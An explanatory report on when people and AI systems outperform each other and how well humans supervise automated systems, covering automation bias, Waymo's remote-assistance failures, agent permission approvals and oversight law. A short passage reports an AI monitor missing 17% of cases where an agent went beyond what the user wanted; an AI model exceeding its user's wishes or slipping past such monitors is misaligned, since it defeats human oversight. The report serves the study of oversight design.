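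As a machine improves, it becomes harder for a person and the machine together to do better than either alone. Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time, the person gets half of its errors right, and the two disagree on 10% of questions. To beat the machine alone, the pair must choose correctly in more than 95% of those disagreements. This has happened in chess. Cummings cites a 2005 contest in which two novices with three computers beat a leading chess computer, and also beat grandmasters who had one computer each. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person can rarely improve on their moves.

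When there are more than two possible answers, discussion can also correct some cases that both the person and the machine got wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the pair may choose an answer that neither proposed at first. A doctor who suspects flu and a program that suggests pneumonia might arrive at tuberculosis after comparing their reasons.

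### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive g means the combination did better.

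| Experiments included | Compared with | g |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Choosing among given options | Whichever was better alone | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | Whichever was better alone | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | People alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | The AI alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 results covered them, but the difference between creating and choosing was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI, because the person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts.

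In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results depended on whether people knew when to trust the AI. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In another experiment with the same design, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was again right 73% of the time.

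If the people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, these figures show how often people chose correctly when only one side was right. With the hotel reviews, they did so in about 60% of such cases and needed 69% to match the AI. With the birds, they did so in about 86% and needed 61% to match people working alone. The required rate was only slightly lower for the birds, so most of the difference in results came from better choices. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on themselves.

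The averages hide very large differences between experiments. The comparison with whichever was better alone is also a little unfair to the pair, because the higher of two measured scores is probably partly luck. The +0.64, however, may be too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published.

### Experiments with stronger models

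*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of these experiments used programs that sort things into categories and predate current language models. A stronger model can explain itself and discuss a case, which might help a person choose, but it also makes fewer errors for the person to correct.

In an experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a person working with both a language model and a conventional optimisation program scored about 10% higher than the better of two pairings, the person with the program or the model with the program. Participants managed stock in three scenarios, each with the same demand and deliveries for everyone. They started from the program's recommendation, either directly or after the language model had revised it. People who received the revised version scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better pairing.

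This result is very unlikely to be due to chance in who took part (p = 0.0001). But that calculation accounts for differences between participants, not between scenarios, and there were only three scenarios. With a different pattern of demand, the person's changes might make things worse.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a less encouraging test, in which software chose between a person's answer and a model's. On one set of 717 questions, unaided people were right 46.1% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 53.4%. The best combination only matched Sonnet's score. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had given it would have scored 70.4%. People were often right when Sonnet was wrong, but the software could not identify those cases.

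Help from a model did not reliably make people more accurate either. One kind of help raised their accuracy to 50.2%, and another lowered it to 44.7%.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 medical diagnoses that people and AI models made from over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than people or models alone, and groups with several of each did best. The article's explanation is that people and models make different kinds of errors, which partly cancel out.

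### Designs that produced gains

A group of people and machines can be more accurate than any of its members without anyone deciding whom to trust. Suppose three diagnosticians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If two of the three are AI models that always make the same mistakes, they outvote the doctor whenever they disagree with the doctor, and accuracy stays at 80%. Replacing one of the models with a second doctor brings accuracy back to about 90%, provided the errors of all three are unrelated.

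Averaging does the same for numbers. Suppose a person's estimates of how many crates a shop will sell are typically off by 12, and a machine's by 10. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, then:

typical error of the average = ½ × √(12² + 10² + 2r × 12 × 10)

Here r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the average is typically off by 7.8 crates. With r at 0.8 it is off by 10.4, slightly worse than the machine alone. The average beats the machine when r is below 0.65. This is how the forecasting system that was less accurate than a prediction market could improve the market's forecasts. Averaging works best if the person answers before seeing the machine's estimate, because otherwise she may move towards it and copy its errors.

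Designers can also divide the task in advance, so that the person and the machine each do only what they do better. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected tested this. The average gain over the better side alone was g = +0.22, but with so few results it could easily be chance. Alternatively, a person can guide a machine that does most of the work. In an experiment Cummings describes, one operator supervised several robots on a search. When the operator could coach the automated planner, the results were up to 50% better than the planner's alone.

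Researchers have put much more effort into showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. An explanation may even do harm if it makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

A pair can also be worth using when it is less accurate than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in fields such as radiology and bail decisions, rare errors can do far more harm than the rest. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, of which 49 cost $1 each and one costs $1,000, for a total of $1,049. If a person catches the expensive error but wrongly reverses 20 correct answers, at $1 each, the pair makes 69 errors, which cost $69 in total.

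## How well people supervise autonomous systems

A person who catches one very serious error in a thousand cases can be worth having beside a machine, but only if they are still paying attention when it happens. Many designs depend on a person to watch the machine work, approve its actions or take over when it fails. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people often do this badly, especially when the machine is nearly always right. How well they do it also depends heavily on how the job is designed.

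### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more may depend on the person left in charge of it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argues that a designer may see the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

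Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

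The operator also has to know how the plant has been running. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time for this.

Citing Mackworth's work on long watches, Bainbridge wrote that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything changes. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because if a company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way of telling which of its decisions are wrong.

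She thought the problem might get worse with time. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and their successors would not have that experience.

Her remedies depended on how quickly a failure develops. If stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should shut itself down. If a failure takes minutes, a person can deal with it, provided they practice regularly at the controls or in a simulator. If it takes seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers can't make that reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control.

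Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements of its own. Later experiments support much of it, though they support its claims about attention more strongly than its claims about skill.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and everyone knew that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took the action 65% of the time.

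Experts are less susceptible to a machine's mistakes, but not immune. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI program, some of which were deliberately wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologist's experience | When the suggested rating was right | When it was wrong |
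|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of the mammograms wrong. That group had only five radiologists, and no patient's health was at stake, so the exact figures may not hold in a hospital.

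A hospital can still benefit from such a program, as the Swedish breast-screening trial found, because the program is usually right. But automation bias causes harm in the cases where the program is wrong, which are the cases a supervisor is there to catch.

### Taking over a car

Some cars drive themselves on motorways, but the driver must take over when alerted. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long this takes. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and less time when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration.

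A driver taking over from an automated system may have their hands on the wheel within 2.7 seconds, in which time a car at 90 km/h travels about 68 metres. But Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, and a car at that speed covers nearly a kilometre in that time.

The average takeover time is also the wrong figure to design for, because the slow drivers are the ones who crash. In a study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. Ten seconds' warning would be enough for most of these drivers but would leave the slowest unprepared.

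Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not ensure that they will step in when the car makes a mistake. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. After about half an hour of nearly perfect driving, the car failed to steer round an object in its lane, and 28% of the drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it. They had detected and recognised it, but many expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected that expectation.

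### Losing the skill

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) asked whether doctors who regularly use such a program become worse at examinations without it.

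The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the AI program and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though HMP Global Learning Network gives a wide range of uncertainty, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

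Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the program. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Randomised trials have usually found that such programs increase detection, yet the centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with the program switched on, also below the original 28.4%, which suggests that something else may have changed.

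The comparison also covered only about three months on either side of the change. Doctors who have each performed thousands of colonoscopies are unlikely to lose the skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the program to mark something, which would be easier to reverse.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their manual flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble tracking their position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge expected both manual and cognitive skills to fade, but this small study suggests that the cognitive skills, which a supervisor needs to notice that something is wrong, are more at risk.

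### The school bus in Austin

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so their operators use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. One such exchange went wrong in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo finished installing a correction meant to stop its cars from passing school buses.

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The road has two lanes in each direction and no barrier between them. The weather was clear, the bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened next:

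1. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo car.
4. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the findings, since investigators are still working out the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, expected the full report to take 12 to 24 months. The preliminary account does not explain why the worker answered "No".

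How Waymo organises the job may have contributed. Its remote workers do not follow particular cars. A request goes to any available worker certified for it, who usually answers within seconds and then waits for a request from another car. A driver on East Oltorf Street would have seen the bus slow down and its lights come on, but the worker had to start from a question about a scene already under way, much like Bainbridge's operator answering an alarm.

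The question also covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could mean that the worker had missed the lights or had not recognised the bus, and the car could not determine which. Waymo judges its workers on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage them to answer before they have looked properly.

The car could have made better use of the answer. It had stopped, so its software presumably had some evidence that the signals were on. Suppose it put the chance at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and suppose that workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds are:

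9 × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.18

After one worker answers "No", there is still about a 16% chance that children are crossing in front of a bus with its lights flashing. A second "No" from another worker would reduce that to about 0.4%, if the two workers' mistakes are unrelated. The car could also have waited for the stop arms to fold in, which would have delayed it by about a minute. When children may be crossing, a single "No" should not override strong evidence from the car's own cameras.

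Waymo and its competitors have said their cars can reject bad advice from a remote worker. They probably can when the advice conflicts with something the car detects clearly. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. It is much harder for a car to reject bad advice on a question it sent to the worker because it was uncertain of the answer.

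Waymo says that its workers advise the car and the car does the driving. Koopman argues against this in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, saying that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. The worker in Austin did not touch the controls, but the car went when the worker's answer implied that it could.

### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they use remote workers. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published the following month, says that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo told him that the figure was a trade secret, but said that requests for help per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a worker answers.

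Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in mid-February about 70 workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, where workers need a Philippine driving licence and training in the road rules of the places where the cars drive. No other company in the inquiry used workers abroad.

Companies differ in how they run remote assistance for driverless vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts for the people who assist Aurora's trucks. In the same set of replies, Tesla reports about 7.5 hours of active work per shift. Tesla's workers can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but at the time of its reply had never used it outside training.

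Markey's office also compared how long a signal takes to travel between car and worker.

| Company | Usual delay one way, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 (500 at worst) |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 |
| Waymo, workers abroad | 250 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Zoox | No average in the report (333 at worst) |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

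The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters for Tesla, but much less for a stationary car waiting for an answer, because a person takes several seconds to study the scene and reply. A ban on foreign workers would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because the worker who gave it was in Michigan. The missing frequency figures are the inquiry's most important finding, because without them nobody outside the companies can work out how often workers make mistakes or whether there are enough workers.

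Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistance may be an important safeguard, but asked the federal regulator to investigate it. California has gone further, adopting rules in April that require companies to train and certify remote assistants and, since 1 July, to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Assistants must have a driving licence, which can be from another country.

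### When every car asks at once

The companies keep secret how often cars need help, so any estimate of the workload has to assume a rate. If each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help an hour, that makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour. Seventy workers can supply 4,200 minutes, so they would be busy 71% of the time. The table's estimates of how many requests would have to wait come from a standard call-centre formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that any worker can take any request.

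| Help per car per hour | Share of workers' time needed | Requests that have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 71% | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 minute 20 seconds | 95% | About 6 in 10 |
| 2 minutes | 143% | Nearly all, in a queue that keeps growing |

A company could therefore go from almost no waiting to serious delays if its cars need only 20 more seconds of help an hour. Waymo's waits would be longer than these because its workers handle only the types of requests they are certified for.

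The assumption that requests are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose 500 cars meet the same problem at once and each needs a minute of help. The other 2,500 cars keep about 42 workers busy as usual, so the remaining 28 take about 18 minutes to clear the queue. To clear it in two minutes, the company would need 250 free workers, who would be idle on an ordinary day.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests close together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

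Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. San Francisco's transportation authority reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases (SFCTA, 2026). One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars got in firefighters' way at two fires, one of them at the substation.

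Stanford CIS points out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights while asking remote workers for fewer confirmations. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. Requesting fewer is probably the right remedy, since no company will keep hundreds of spare workers on duty, but it removes a human check during an emergency. The safety of this change depends on how often the workers' answers corrected a mistake, which Waymo has not published. At a city hearing in March, it also declined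 to give the ratio of remote workers to cars.

### Approving what AI agents do

Similarly, a programming agent can ask the user for permission before it deletes a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests.

That figure alone does not show that people approve requests without looking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A user who rejects 70 at random will approve about nine of the harmful ones. Another user might reject all 10 harmful requests and 60 that were merely unnecessary. Both users approve 93% of requests, but only the second is an effective safeguard. To tell them apart, researchers would have to insert known harmful requests among the real ones and count how many each user catches. Users are more likely to resemble the first if they miss rare harmful requests the way people miss rare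 targets in luggage X-rays.

Many users let the agent act without asking for approval. In Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, new users did this in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could be better supervision, because they concentrate on the steps that worry them, but it could also be the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people cannot keep up. The study did not measure how many harmful actions users missed.

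Another option is to have a second model approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's version mistakenly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A careful user who reads every request might do better than that, but a tired one probably would not.

### What the law requires of supervisors

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisors must be able to:

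- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not cover military systems and leaves most rules for cars to separate vehicle law.

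These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A company can easily supply a stop button, and a supervisor with enough time can reverse a decision about a loan. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no more likely to notice events the computer had not reported. Pairs watching together did no better than people working alone. This supports the Act's requirement that two people confirm a match separately, since two people looking at the same screen together may each rely on the other.

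Article 14 is most demanding when a supervisor has to notice odd behaviour in a system that almost never misbehaves. Authority and training will not keep someone alert to that for a whole shift, so a company can meet this duty only if software flags the odd cases.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, is less specific about the supervisor. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see clearly how to switch the weapon on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the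 reviews if there is an urgent military need. Contract terms that OpenAI published in early 2026 still referred to the 2023 version. The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without Congress.

Because what counts as "appropriate" depends on the situation, a commander can satisfy the directive mainly by deciding beforehand where, when and against what to use a weapon. People have time to exercise judgement at that stage, whether or not the rest should be left to a machine.

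Supervising an autonomous system is harder during an attack. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot's software had classified friendly aircraft as missiles, and the operators had very little time to decide whether to trust the classification. A Defense Science Board review found that they had been trained to trust the software. Their authority to stop the system would have satisfied most definitions of human control, but they lacked the time and information to use it well.

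### Measures that help

Having the machine supervise the person works well where the machine can act reliably. The person stays in practice by doing the task, and boredom does not affect the monitoring. In most new cars, the driver drives and software monitors for an imminent collision. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars that only warn the driver had 27% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle than the same models without a warning. Cars that also brake automatically had 50% fewer.

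People take each request more seriously when they are asked less often. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals whose computers warned doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. One hospital ranked its warnings by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other showed them all the same way. Doctors followed 29% of the warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. They followed 100% of the most severe warnings at the first hospital, where the computer blocked those combinations, and 34% at the second. The hospitals may have differed in other ways too.

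A sandbox has a similar effect for AI agents. It is a closed-off part of a computer where the agent can change only certain files and reach only certain websites, so most of its actions are harmless and need no approval. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. At that rate, a user who had been reading 100 requests a day would read 16.

Bainbridge's strongest recommendation was practice, and the evidence for it is positive but limited. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who took back a monitoring task from the computer for ten minutes were better at noticing its failures afterwards. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues let some people experience a diagnostic computer's mistakes during training. They checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but were about as likely to follow a wrong one. Waymo retrains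 its remote workers every six months, partly with simulations built from recordings of real events. The company has not published whether this training reduces their mistakes.
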